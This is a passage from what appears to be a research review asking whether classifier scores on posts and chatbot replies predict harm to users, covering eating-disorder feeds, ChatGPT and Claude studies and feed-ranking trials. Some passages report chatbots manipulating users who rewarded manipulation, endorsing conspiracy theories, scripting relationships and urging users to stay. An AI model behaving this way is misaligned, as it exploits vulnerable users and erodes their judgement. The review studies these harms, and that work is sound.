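Research on prior illness has the same ambiguity. *A harsher reality for adolescents with depression on social media* (Janssen, Valkenburg and colleagues, 2025) found that depressed teenagers posted as often and scrolled for as long as other teenagers but felt twice as insecure. Age may matter too. HealthDay's *Moderate Social Media Use Tied to the Best Well-Being Outcomes in Teens* (2026) describes a study of 100,991 students. Among girls in grades 7 to 9, the odds of low well-being were about three times as high for the heaviest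 users as for moderate users. Among boys in those grades, they were just over twice as high.

### What prevalence hides

Prevalence doesn't measure how sensitive people are or who sees which items. Suppose a thousand users each view 100 items, and 1% of the 100,000 views are of items that the classifier flags. Prevalence is 1% whether every user sees one flagged item or twenty users see fifty each and the rest see none.

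| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 1% | 1% |
| People harmed if harm starts after ten items | 0 | 20 |
| People harmed if one item is enough | 1,000 | 20 |

If harm starts after ten items, a company that halves flagged views in case B can report that prevalence fell to 0.5%, but all twenty people are still harmed because each still sees 25 flagged items. Concentration isn't always worse, though. If a single item does all the damage, as a video of a killing might, case A harms fifty times as many people as case B.

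So far everyone has had the same threshold. Suppose instead that harm adds up with each flagged view, but only twenty of the thousand users are vulnerable. Each flagged view does one unit of harm to a vulnerable person and none to anyone else. Case A then produces 20 units of harm. If chance decides who sees the flagged items in case B, it also produces 20 units on average, because 2% of users are vulnerable. But if the twenty people who see all the flagged items are the twenty vulnerable ones, case B produces 1,000 units.

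In general, if $v$ is a person's vulnerability and $x$ the number of flagged items they see, the average harm per person is

$$E[vx]=E[v]\,E[x]+\operatorname{Cov}(v,x).$$

The first term is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 in every case. The covariance, which measures how much exposure and vulnerability vary together, is 0 in case A and 0.98 in the worst version of case B, where it accounts for nearly all the harm.

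An experiment on a random sample can estimate average vulnerability, and a platform's records show average exposure, but multiplying the two leaves out their covariance, meaning any tendency for more exposed people to be more or less vulnerable than average. Allen, Watts and Rand made this kind of calculation for vaccine stories. Their estimate is too low if the people who saw the most alarming stories were also the easiest to dissuade from getting vaccinated, and too high if those people had already decided against it.

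### How vulnerable people end up with the most exposure

A feed that learns from its users tends to produce the worst version of case B. TikTok picks the next video partly by how long the user watched earlier ones, and since videos last about 30 seconds on average, it soon collects many of these watch times. A user who watches one kind of video slightly longer than other users do can then be shown much more of it.

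Suppose 1% of a girl's feed is about dieting, and she watches dieting videos 20% longer than other videos. If every update of the feed multiplies the odds of a dieting video by 1.2, then after twenty updates the odds are

$$\tfrac{1}{99}\times 1.2^{20}\approx 0.39$$

to 1, which means that 28% of her feed is about dieting. A friend who watches everything for equally long stays at 1%. Real systems are more complicated and often mix in other topics on purpose, but the automated accounts in the TikTok audit diverged in much the same way.

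The feeds of real patients with eating disorders also differ sharply from other people's. In *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024) analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered in one month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 without. According to a summary in *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, the patients' feeds contained 146% more videos focused on appearance, 335% more on dieting and 4,343% more "toxic" pro-anorexia videos.

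The patients were much more likely than others to receive dieting videos, but only slightly more likely to engage actively with them, for example by pressing "like". In their review *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026) take this as a sign that the feed responds to passive signals such as watch time. The patients also found it much harder to stop using TikTok, although they spent no more time on it than the others.

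None of this proves that the videos made anyone more ill. As with Meta's Instagram study, the illness may have come first and shaped the feed. The review does cover some experimental evidence of short-term harm, in which young women felt less satisfied with their bodies after watching pro-anorexia or dieting videos. It is still unclear whether months of such videos worsen an eating disorder. One study followed 229 Belgian girls for about nine months and found no significant effect of TikTok use on body image, but it was too small to rule one out.

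A chatbot can produce case B without ranking anything, because it replies to whatever the user brings up. Someone with an eating disorder may ask about calories every day, while most people rarely do. A chatbot that remembers past conversations may also return to the subject unprompted. Training can make this worse. In simulations, chatbots that learned from users' approval came to manipulate the 2% of users who rewarded manipulation.

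### Recovery videos

People with an illness often look for others who have it, and some of them benefit. Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025) note in *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’* that TikTok can make young people with eating disorders feel less alone. A company that shields vulnerable people from everything on the subject would cut them off from this support. It would also treat adults as unable to decide what is good for them.

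Helpful and harmful videos are hard to separate. In *Blurring the Boundaries*, Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues (2026) examined 250 TikTok posts with hashtags for eating disorder recovery and found that many contained both helpful and potentially harmful material. Over half contained encouragement, education or honest accounts of getting better, and half contained material that could reinforce the disorder, such as calorie counts and before-and-after pictures.

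In a month of TikTok data from 42 people with eating disorders, each person received an average of 139 recovery videos and 39 that promoted eating disorders. A filter that removed both kinds would take away between three and four recovery videos for each pro-disorder one. People who received more of one kind also tended to receive more of the other, with a rank correlation of 0.91, or 0.81 after adjusting for the total number of videos they received. Watching recovery videos may lead TikTok to recommend pro-disorder ones, or some patients may be interested in both.

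Neither kind of video predicted how severe a patient's symptoms were. But with 42 patients, the study could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.41 or more, so we can't tell from it whether recovery videos help a little, do a little harm or do nothing.

Interviews suggest that an item's effect can change for the same person, because someone can be right to look for support and still be worse off for what the feed then adds. The young people Parnell and colleagues interviewed described watching one recovery video and then receiving a stream of harmful ones, a pattern the researchers called "From Helpful to Unhelpful". Some people with eating disorders told Loughborough University researchers, in interviews for *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people*, that they felt "bombarded" with adverts for diets and fitness after engaging with material about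 the illness.

### What the company would have to know

A company that scores items by person needs to know things that many people would rather keep private. The user profiles in *Safe for Whom?* contain 14 kinds of information, including income, debt, religion, ethnicity, health and family situation. Leaking such profiles would do far more damage than leaking a list of harmful posts. A profile that lets a company protect someone from diet advertising would also let an advertiser target that person.

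A company may not need all 14. For questions about diet, both the professionals and the chatbot users ranked health and age highest, and in the anorexia example one fact about the girl's health is enough to change the answer. But the researchers asked people only what they would be likely to mention, and someone who is ashamed of an eating disorder may well leave it out.

Vulnerability also changes over time. Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues (2024), in *Changing or stable?*, estimated the effects of social media on each of 297 Dutch teenagers twice, six months apart. The two estimates for happiness correlated at only 0.11, although the teenagers' average happiness was quite stable, correlating at 0.73. About half moved between the groups with negative, neutral and positive effects, and just 3% were in the negative group both times. A COVID-19 lockdown fell between the two measurements, and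 noise in the individual estimates would also lower the correlation, so true vulnerability may be steadier than this. Still, a company that labelled teenagers "vulnerable" from three weeks of data would soon be protecting many of the wrong people.

Feeds already respond to vulnerability without labeling users as vulnerable. TikTok can fill the feed of a girl with anorexia with dieting videos based on her watch time alone. A company could use the same viewing history to count how many dieting videos she has seen, without recording a diagnosis. The count would still be sensitive, since watching many such videos may be a sign of illness, but it would add little to the data the company already holds.

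A chatbot can offer some protection without knowing anything about the user. The weight-loss answer warned people with a history of disordered eating to consult a professional, but only at the end, after the instructions for weighing, measuring and cutting calories. The chatbot could have put the warning first or, before giving a plan, asked whether the user had ever had an eating disorder.

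## Do message-level scores predict how chatbot users fare?

A chatbot company can score every reply it sends, but it rarely learns how the person who received those replies is doing a month later. To test whether the scores predict this, researchers need both pieces of information about the same people, which OpenAI and MIT collected in their trial of 981 ChatGPT users. Of the two papers reporting the results, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analyses mainly the conversations, and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses mainly how the participants fared.

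The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three kinds of chatbot with three kinds of conversation. Some people typed, while others spoke with either a formal, businesslike voice (the neutral voice) or a spirited, openly emotional one (the engaging voice). A third of the participants received a daily personal prompt, such as to reflect on a treasured memory. Another third received a non-personal one, such as to learn to budget, and the rest could talk about anything.

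Four questionnaires measured the outcomes: loneliness (scored from 1 to 4), socialising with family and friends (0 to 5), emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) and problematic use (1 to 5). Problematic use means compulsive use that cuts into sleep, work or other activities.

The researchers wrote 25 classifiers to score the conversations. Each one prompts a language model with a question. Five detect broad themes in a conversation, such as loneliness. The other twenty detect specific cues, such as a user seeking comfort or ChatGPT calling someone "honey", and run only when a related broad classifier is triggered. The classifiers detect emotion rather than harm, so a user can trigger one just by telling the chatbot that it is a great friend.

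### More flags, better or worse outcomes

The table shows how the flags and the outcomes differed between groups. Fang and colleagues adjusted the outcomes for each person's earlier score, age, gender and time spent with ChatGPT.

| Comparison | Emotional flags | Loneliness | Socialising | Dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal instead of open-ended conversations | More, from both user and ChatGPT | +0.03 | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
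| Text instead of neutral voice | More from ChatGPT | +0.04 | −0.01 | +0.07 | +0.03 |
| Text instead of engaging voice | More from ChatGPT | +0.03 | −0.03 | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| One standard deviation more daily use | More | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.11 | +0.04 |

Personal conversations triggered more classifiers than open-ended ones. People who had personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier, but also slightly less dependent on ChatGPT and with less problematic use. No single flag count could have predicted all three results, because the outcomes moved in different directions. A company that discouraged personal conversations because of the flags might have reduced loneliness but increased dependence.

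The flags did better at comparing text with voice. ChatGPT's typed messages contained more emotional cues than its spoken ones, and people who typed had worse outcomes. But this success depends on the choice of classifiers. Fang and colleagues also wrote 18 classifiers for supportive and socially improper behaviour, and text looked best on many of them. ChatGPT showed empathy in 47% of its text messages, 43% of its messages in the engaging voice and 29% in the neutral one. It ignored signs that the user was uncomfortable or needed space in 3% of text messages, compared with 14% for the engaging voice. A company that rewarded empathy and penalised ignored boundaries would have ranked text safest, while one that treated emotional cues as a warning would have ranked it riskiest.

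The flags also predicted outcomes poorly for the two voices. The engaging voice produced more emotional cues than the neutral voice, but its users were, if anything, less dependent. Heavy users of the neutral voice also socialised less and had more problematic use than heavy users of text. Non-personal conversations triggered fewer classifiers than personal ones, but their outcomes did not clearly differ from those of open-ended conversations.

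All these differences are small. The largest difference between conditions is 0.11 points on a five-point scale, on which the average participant scored 1.45 after the first week.

### What the random assignment can show

Because the researchers assigned conditions at random, an unadjusted comparison between text and voice would show the effect of the chatbot type. Adjusting for usage time complicates this, because the chatbot type affected how long people used it. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, neutral-voice users 5.56 and engaging-voice users 6.16.

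Suppose we compare text users and engaging-voice users who all spent eight minutes a day with the chatbot. That is nearly twice the average for text but not far above the average for the engaging voice. The text users in this comparison are therefore unusually keen, and such people may be more prone to dependence whichever version they get. Adjusting for time spent could make text look worse than it is. It also leaves out any harm the engaging voice did by keeping people talking longer, which a company would want to count.

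The researchers also had to estimate how long people spent typing. They counted the time between two messages if it was under a minute, and counted longer gaps as 15 seconds. Someone who spent two minutes writing a question would be recorded as spending 15 seconds. Text users may therefore have spent longer with ChatGPT than the voice users they were matched with, which could again make text look worse.

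There is also a problem with the statistics. Fang and colleagues' main regression table lists 4,896 residual degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of independent observations minus the number of quantities estimated. With 981 people and nine coefficients, it should be 972. But

$$5\times 981-9=4{,}896,$$

which suggests that the analysis counted each person five times, perhaps once for each round of surveys. If it did, the standard errors are too small by a factor of about $\sqrt5\approx2.2$.

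Correcting for this would shrink the effect of personal conversations on dependence from 2.9 standard errors to 1.3, which could easily be chance. The difference in dependence between text and the engaging voice would fall from 5.7 standard errors to about 2.5, so it would probably remain significant. Fang and colleagues also fitted a model that properly allows for repeated measurements of the same person and averages over the weeks instead of using only the last one. In that model, none of the four outcomes differed significantly between conditions, but longer use was still significantly linked to worse results on all of them.

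So the trial doesn't firmly establish that the flags were wrong about personal conversations or that they were right about text. Dropout adds to the uncertainty, because only 981 of the 2,539 enrollees completed the study. If the engaging voice kept some people in the trial who would have dropped out of the text group, the groups were no longer alike by the end.

The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Participants became slightly less lonely and socialised less over the four weeks, but we can't tell whether ChatGPT or the time of year was responsible.

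### Do the flags add anything to a clock?

The heaviest users fared worst in the trial and also set off more classifiers. By the end, the top tenth socialised less, and their dependence and problematic use had increased. Phang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.217 between usage time and the change in socialising, so usage time accounts for less than 5% of the variation in that change.

Longer conversations are also more likely to be flagged by mistake, because the researchers flagged a whole conversation if any one message in it set off a classifier. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, a 10-message conversation has about a 10% chance of being wrongly flagged, and a 100-message one has about a 63% chance.

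To correct for this, Phang and colleagues tried replacing the yes-or-no flag with the score

$$1-\frac{\binom{N-m}{K}}{\binom{N}{K}},$$

where $N$ is the number of messages, $m$ is how many were flagged and $K$ is the length of a standard conversation. The score is the chance that $K$ messages picked at random would include at least one flagged message. If $K$ is 10, a conversation of 100 messages with one false flag scores 0.10, about the same as the risk for a short conversation. With this correction the heaviest users' scores came down relative to everyone else's, but the overall pattern stayed the same. Accidental flags therefore explain only part of it.

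A company already knows how long each person uses its chatbot, so the flags are useful only if they add information beyond usage time. Phang and colleagues found that usage time predicted emotional conversation better than any other factor they examined. They did not report whether people with more flags fared worse than others who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, so usage time alone might predict how users fare as well as the 25 classifiers do.

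The flags do correlate with people's attitudes. Among about 400 users who answered a survey on the ChatGPT website, those who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations flagged as emotional. In a sample of about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode, most people rarely or never set off a typical classifier, but a few did so in more than half of their conversations. In the trial, people who were lonelier at the start set off more classifiers, so a high count may partly reflect how they felt before they began.

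Comparing flag rates between products can be misleading for the same reason. In ordinary use, most classifiers fired three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. When researchers assigned people to voice or text, this pattern disappeared, and ChatGPT produced more emotional cues in text. People who want an emotional conversation probably choose voice, so a company that looked only at its own records might have attributed the difference to the voice feature rather than to the people using it.

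### Five strengths of friendliness

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot behaved like a friend, much as a drug trial varies the dose, and measured how its users fared.

The friendly behaviour included jokes, claims to have feelings or a personal history, and signs of interest in building a relationship. To control it, the researchers used a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a language model's internal activity while it writes. If $h$ is that activity at one layer of the model, the chatbot works with

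$$h'=h+\lambda v,$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ is the dose. They trained $v$ on pairs of replies, one friendly and one detached, so that adding it made the friendly kind more likely. The doses were −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, from coldest to warmest, and the model was Meta's Llama 3.1. Unlike an instruction to be friendly, the vector kept working when users asked the chatbot to behave differently.

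Before the main trials, 297 people rated the chatbot at various doses. Their ratings of how relationship-seeking it seemed rose linearly with $\lambda$, and its replies stayed coherent. We can therefore treat the dose as an item score with little detection error.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed their emotional lives or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 had a single session and, about a month later, answered follow-up questions, bringing the total to 3,534.

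People became more attached to the friendly versions than to the cold ones, but attachment peaked at a dose of about 0.5 and was lower at 1. How engaging people found the chatbot and how much they wanted AI companionship in future followed similar curves. The researchers suggest that the warmest version put people off by showing too much emotion for a machine.

A company that relied on the friendliness score could therefore make attachment worse by lowering the score. If it cut its chatbot's dose from 1 to 0.5, every reply would look less manipulative, but users would become more attached. The median chatbot released in 2025 behaved like a dose of about 0.28, and chatbots have been getting friendlier, which moves them towards the dose at which attachment peaks.

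This is not a structural failure, because once the company knows the shape of the curve, it can convert friendliness into expected attachment and use that as its score. But it has to measure attachment to learn that shape. The curve is also an average over people and over a month of conversations, so it doesn't show how one extra affectionate reply would affect a particular person.

### Liking less, wanting more

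Many companies also collect a different item score, the user's own rating of a conversation. Kirk and colleagues asked for ratings from 0 to 100 after every session. After the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had come to find the friendly versions less engaging and the cold ones more engaging. They rated the two about equally helpful throughout.

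Attachment moved the other way. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that their conversations had finished. Their sadness was 6 points higher with the friendly versions. It rose over the month for everyone, but faster with the friendly versions. Meanwhile, people felt less and less understood by the chatbot.

The rise in sadness came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the chatbot, so some of it may be ordinary regret at an ending rather than steadily growing attachment. But participants' behaviour also suggested attachment. At the end of the study, 44% chose to spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot when they could have left immediately. They had reported much more sadness than those who left.

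To see whether liking and attachment came apart in the same people, the researchers fitted two trends for each participant, one for how much they liked the chatbot and one for how sad they were when the conversations ended. They treated falling liking combined with rising sadness as a sign of dependency, and 23% of participants showed it. The pattern was more common with friendly versions than with cold ones, by

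$$\frac{1}{23}\approx 4.3$$

percentage points when the fraction is written as a percentage. In other words, for every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a cold one, one more showed the pattern. When the researchers compared friendly versions that discussed emotional topics with cold ones that discussed politics, it was one in 11.

This pattern is not a diagnosis, because the classification uses only the direction of each trend. Someone whose liking fell very slightly and whose sadness rose very slightly would count. The end-of-study sadness could also have placed some people in the group.

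Friendliness made no detectable difference to broader measures of health. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connection into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. The estimated effect on social health was 0.04 standard deviations, also consistent with no effect.

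These results are precise, and they count against the idea that a month with a friendly chatbot noticeably harms the average person. But they can't rule out serious harm to a few people. If one person in 23 got worse by one standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would fall by 0.043 standard deviations, which is still inside the confidence interval. The study doesn't show that this happened.

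The friendly versions also improved people's mood straight after a conversation, by about 2.5 points out of 100, though the benefit faded over the month. After four weeks, people with friendly chatbots were no better off, contrary to what you would have expected from adding up these small improvements.

### Emotional conversations and the choice of outcome

Topic had a clearer effect on health than friendliness did. After a month, people who had discussed their emotional lives had slightly worse emotional health than people who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They also relied more on the chatbot, by 7 points in the first week and 10 in the last.

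This seems to conflict with the OpenAI trial, where personal conversations were associated with less dependence. That result may have been due to chance, but the two trials also made different comparisons. The OpenAI trial compared personal conversations with conversations about anything, including one's feelings, while Kirk's compared them with policy debates.

The studies also measured different things. The OpenAI questionnaire included statements for people to agree or disagree with, such as one about feeling "an unbearable emptiness" when the chatbot distanced itself. Kirk and colleagues asked whether people had acted on the chatbot's advice or wished they could discuss problems with it between sessions. Someone could easily say yes to Kirk and colleagues' questions without feeling any emptiness. Taking good advice may not be harmful, so a company may learn little about harm from a score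 that predicts reliance.

It is also unclear whether the emotional conversations hurt anyone. People who talked about politics for a month had better emotional health than people who had a single session, by 0.09 standard deviations, while people who talked about their feelings for a month did about as well as the single-session group. The political conversations may have helped while the emotional ones did nothing, in which case the harm was missing out on something better.

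### One session or a month

Companies often test a chatbot in a single session, but in Kirk's trials a single session mostly would not have revealed these effects. After a month of regular use, the friendly versions raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points compared with the cold ones. For people who had only one session, the difference a month later was 1.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Belief that AI is conscious followed the same pattern, with an increase of 4.9 points after a month of use and 0.9 after one session. Emotional topics also had no detectable effect on emotional health after a single session.

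The researchers assigned the dose at random within each group, so the 5.8 and the 1.3 are both causal estimates. They did not randomise who got one session and who got a month of daily sessions. Both groups came from the same pool of volunteers, but people who sign up for four weeks of daily conversations may differ from those who sign up for a single conversation. This possible difference also weakens the claim that political conversations improved emotional health, which rests on comparing the two groups.

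The groups also differed in timing. The people who used the chatbot for a month answered the final questions straight after their last conversation, while the others had not spoken to it for about four weeks. If a single session had an effect that wore off, recent contact could matter more than the number of sessions.

The goodbye test avoids the timing problem, because both groups took it straight after a conversation. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, and they depended on how friendly the chatbot was only after a month. This suggests that repeated contact matters, though people who volunteer for a month may be more inclined to say goodbye.

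### A million and a half conversations without a follow-up

Trials with a few thousand people can easily miss rare harms. A company can look for these harms in its own records, but those usually don't show what happened to the user afterwards. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, using an automated system that protects users' privacy.

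The researchers rated each conversation for its potential to disempower the user by leading them to false beliefs about reality, replacing their moral judgement with Claude's, or leading them to act against their own values. In one cluster of conversations, people asked for romantic messages to send and received word-for-word scripts, with instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. Some of these conversations ran to more than a hundred exchanges. One suggested message has nothing obviously wrong with it, but someone who sends a hundred of them may be letting Claude conduct the relationship for them.

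Severe cases were rare. According to *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, a summary of the study, about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, one in 2,100 to distort their moral judgements, and one in 6,000 to distort their actions. The rates were higher when people discussed relationships or lifestyle.

These figures count conversations, not people. If cases of severe reality distortion were spread randomly across conversations, someone who had three conversations a day would have a 57% chance of at least one case in a year. But the cases probably cluster among certain users.

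The researchers call what they measured "potential" because they could not see what happened after each conversation. Suppose someone who cares about a forest asks Claude to write a public comment on a plan to build there. Claude has saved them time if the comment expresses their view, but has disempowered them if they send it without believing what it says. The text could be identical in both cases, so a rater would need to know what the person values and what they did, and often neither is in the conversation. Because of privacy restrictions, the researchers also looked at each conversation separately, so they could not see effects that build up across conversations.

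Sometimes the outcome showed up in the transcript. Some users came back regretting that they had sent a message Claude drafted, and said things like "it wasn't me". Others had come to believe conspiracy theories that Claude endorsed, and had acted on those beliefs. Signs of these actual harms were generally more common in conversations with risk factors such as a vulnerable user. This is some evidence that the ratings track harm, but only for people who came back and told Claude about it.

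Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm than to the average conversation. But they tended to rate these conversations poorly when they seemed to have acted on what Claude told them. A thumbs-up given during the conversation reflects how the advice sounded at the time, and any later regret is recorded only if the user returns to report it.

Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations with user feedback, potentially disempowering ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They don't know why. The cause could be a change in Claude, in who leaves feedback, or in how much those users trust Claude.

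### Measuring risk without claiming to measure harm

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) accept that a company can't observe psychological harm from its chat records. They propose to measure risk instead, by looking for eight kinds of behaviour in a chatbot's replies. In four of them, the chatbot claims to be like a person by saying that it is conscious, has emotions, has a body, or has lived a human life. In the other four, it asks the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, presents itself as a substitute for human relationships, promises to agree with the user regardless of the facts, or helps the user invade someone's privacy.

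Their best detector uses a lightweight classifier to pick out suspicious replies and a language model to check them. On replies a human had labelled, 86% of its flags were correct and it caught 76% of the cases, averaged over the eight behaviours. The average F1 score was 0.79. Claims of emotion were the hardest to detect, and no version scored above 0.58 on them.

The detector flagged 14.9% of 6,237 replies in chat logs from the research on delusional spirals, where something had gone wrong, and 1.5% of replies in a broad sample of ordinary conversations. The tenfold difference is encouraging, but part of it may be because the two sets involved different chatbots and different uses.

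In the delusional-spiral logs, the flags also came in clusters. After the chatbot claimed to have emotions, its next reply was 3.6 times as likely as an average reply to make such a claim. After it asked the user to stay for its sake, its next reply was 7.3 times as likely as an average reply to do so. Replies with one kind of flag were also more likely to have others.

Flagged replies can cluster even if one doesn't lead to another. Suppose a fifth of conversations are romantic, half the replies in those are flagged at random, and no other replies are flagged. The overall rate is then 10%, but after any flagged reply, the chance that the next one is flagged is 50%, five times the average. Why flags cluster may not matter to a company that wants to find the conversations worth checking, but it matters a great deal to one deciding whether to step in after the first flag.

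The detector's only input is the chatbot's replies. This protects users' privacy, but the detector cannot identify replies that are harmful only because of who the user is or what they have just said.

Akpinar and colleagues say that a flag is not evidence that a user has been harmed, and that researchers still need to establish which patterns of flags predict bad outcomes. Researchers would have to follow users for months and check whether people with clusters of flags fared worse than people who used the chatbot as much but had no such clusters.

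## Does removing high-scoring posts leave feed users better off?

Researchers can test an item score on a real feed without the platform's help. They ask volunteers to install a browser extension, a small program that alters web pages as they load, and use it to hide, move or add posts according to a fixed rule. They randomly assign some volunteers to the altered feed and later ask all of them how they feel. The method works only in a desktop browser, so volunteers still see the original feed on their phones.

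### Posts that attack the other party

Item scores had one of their clearest successes on X in July and August 2024, during the American election campaign. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; later published in *Science*) used a language model to check every political post in volunteers' feeds for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices or opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that expressed at least four of these counted as hostile, and they made up 10.6% of what people saw.

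Participants used their ordinary feed for three days. For the next week, the researchers pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added extra ones for others. Each group had its own control group. The day after the study ended, the 1,256 people who completed it rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

In the first experiment, with 727 people, exposure to hostile posts fell by 91.2% compared with the control group, and warmth rose by 2.11 points (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). In the second, with 529 people, exposure rose by 23.1% and warmth fell by 2.48 points (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues equate the first effect with undoing about three years of growing hostility between the parties. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought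 the researchers wanted.

If every hostile post did the same damage, the 23.1% increase should have had about a quarter of the effect of the 91.2% cut, or 0.53 points. The estimated effect was nearly five times that, but its confidence interval includes 0.53, so the result is compatible with each post doing equal damage. The added posts also came from other volunteers' feeds and may have differed from what participants usually saw.

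The researchers also placed short surveys in the feed to measure people's emotions while they scrolled. With fewer posts scored as hostile, people rated their anger 5.05 points lower out of 100 (2.42 to 7.68) and their sadness 3.68 points lower (0.94 to 6.42). With more of these posts, both rose by similar amounts. But when people looked back over the whole week, the groups' emotions did not differ significantly.

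### The 2020 election experiments

Larger experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 election had found no such effect. Working with Meta, Nyhan and colleagues showed people fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, and Guess and colleagues replaced the ranking algorithm with a chronological feed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as "robust null effects" on polarization and other political attitudes.

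Neither experiment used a harm score. The first demoted posts from like-minded sources regardless of content, and the second ordered posts by time. The experiments show that a company can change a feed substantially without measurably changing its users' politics, but they are weak evidence about what would happen if it removed the most hostile posts.

Critics argue that a few weeks or months are too short to undo attitudes formed over years, and that people are especially hard to move just before a presidential election. Piccardi's results weaken both criticisms, since one week in the middle of a campaign was enough to change people's feelings a little. But a chronological feed might take longer to have an effect, if it has one.

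A third criticism is that nearly all of these trials change what some users see while everyone else, including the politicians and journalists those users follow, goes on posting as before. If X demoted hostile posts for everyone, people who post for attention would have a reason to write differently, and the effect could be larger than these trials can measure.

### Five new rankings in one trial

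Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people who used Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. Two only reordered posts and comments. One of these raised those that scored high for qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and the other also lowered those that scored high for insults, outrage and similar properties. Two more replaced political posts, one with posts that defied party stereotypes and the other with posts likely to appeal to both parties. The fifth added news from reliable outlets.

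Across all five, an index of hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations (0.003 to 0.051). One part of the index is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. That gap averaged about 40 points and shrank by 1.5 points, a change that on its own is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Only one of the five rankings used a score to push harmful posts down. It reduced the index by 0.042 standard deviations (0.009 to 0.075), while the version that only raised constructive posts reduced it by an insignificant 0.015. These two effects are not statistically distinguishable, so the gap between them is not good evidence for demoting harmful posts. Adding news without removing any posts reduced the index by 0.044, about as much as demotion did.

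The rankings had no detectable effect on general well-being (−0.003 standard deviations, −0.040 to 0.034). People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations (0.014 to 0.062), mainly with the added news and the posts that defied stereotypes. With ten main outcomes, all registered in advance, one or two can easily look significant by chance. After a strict correction for this, the worse experiences would still be significant, but the fall in hostility would not.

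The trial is also evidence against the idea that item-level rules work only briefly. The final survey came about three to four months after the rankings changed, and Stray and colleagues suspect that users had largely adjusted by then.

### Hiding toxic posts

Two further trials hid toxic posts outright. The first followed 742 people on Facebook, X and YouTube for six weeks in the summer of 2022 (ProMarket, *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media*, 2025). *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports that people spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer adverts when toxic posts were hidden. Their own posts and comments also became less toxic, which would benefit whoever read them. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxicity holds people's attention partly by making them curious.

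Spending less time on Facebook could be good or bad for someone, so the first trial couldn't show whether its participants were better off. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (2026), by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, measured this directly in a second trial of 664 people on Facebook, X and Reddit, some during the 2024 election campaign and others in 2025. For the treated group, the extension hid every post or comment that scored above 0.33 on Perspective, a Google classifier that predicts what share of readers would call a text toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to make someone leave a discussion. For half of that group, it also hid posts that portrayed opponents as inferior or less than human, but hiding these too made little difference.

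The filter removed almost all toxic items, which made up 7.75% of what the control group saw and 0.05% of what the treated group saw. After six weeks, however, the treated group's symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations (0.05 to 0.25) higher than the control group's. On screening questionnaires that clinicians use, anxiety rose by 0.7 points out of 21 and depression by 1.0 out of 27. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either, 31% at the start, rose by 12.1 percentage points relative to the control group.

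To test whether hiding any kind of post makes people feel worse, the researchers hid random posts from some of the control group at about the same rate. These people's symptoms did not rise compared with those of people who had nothing hidden (the estimate was −0.08 standard deviations, with an interval of roughly −0.24 to 0.08). It therefore seems that losing toxic posts in particular made symptoms worse.

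### What a rude post is good for

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter cut people off from others. An unpleasant post from a relative can still tell you what that relative is doing. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations in the treated group. The increase in symptoms was larger for people who saw more posts from personal accounts rather than from celebrities and institutions. It was close to zero for people who mostly used Reddit, where users gather around topics more than around people they know.

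Politics may matter in the same way. Among toxic political posts that clearly favoured one party, about three to four times as many favoured the user's own side as favoured the other. A furious post by someone on your side may make you dislike the other party but also feel less alone in your views. Removing it could then reduce hostility but increase loneliness, so whether the filter helped would depend on which outcome you measured.

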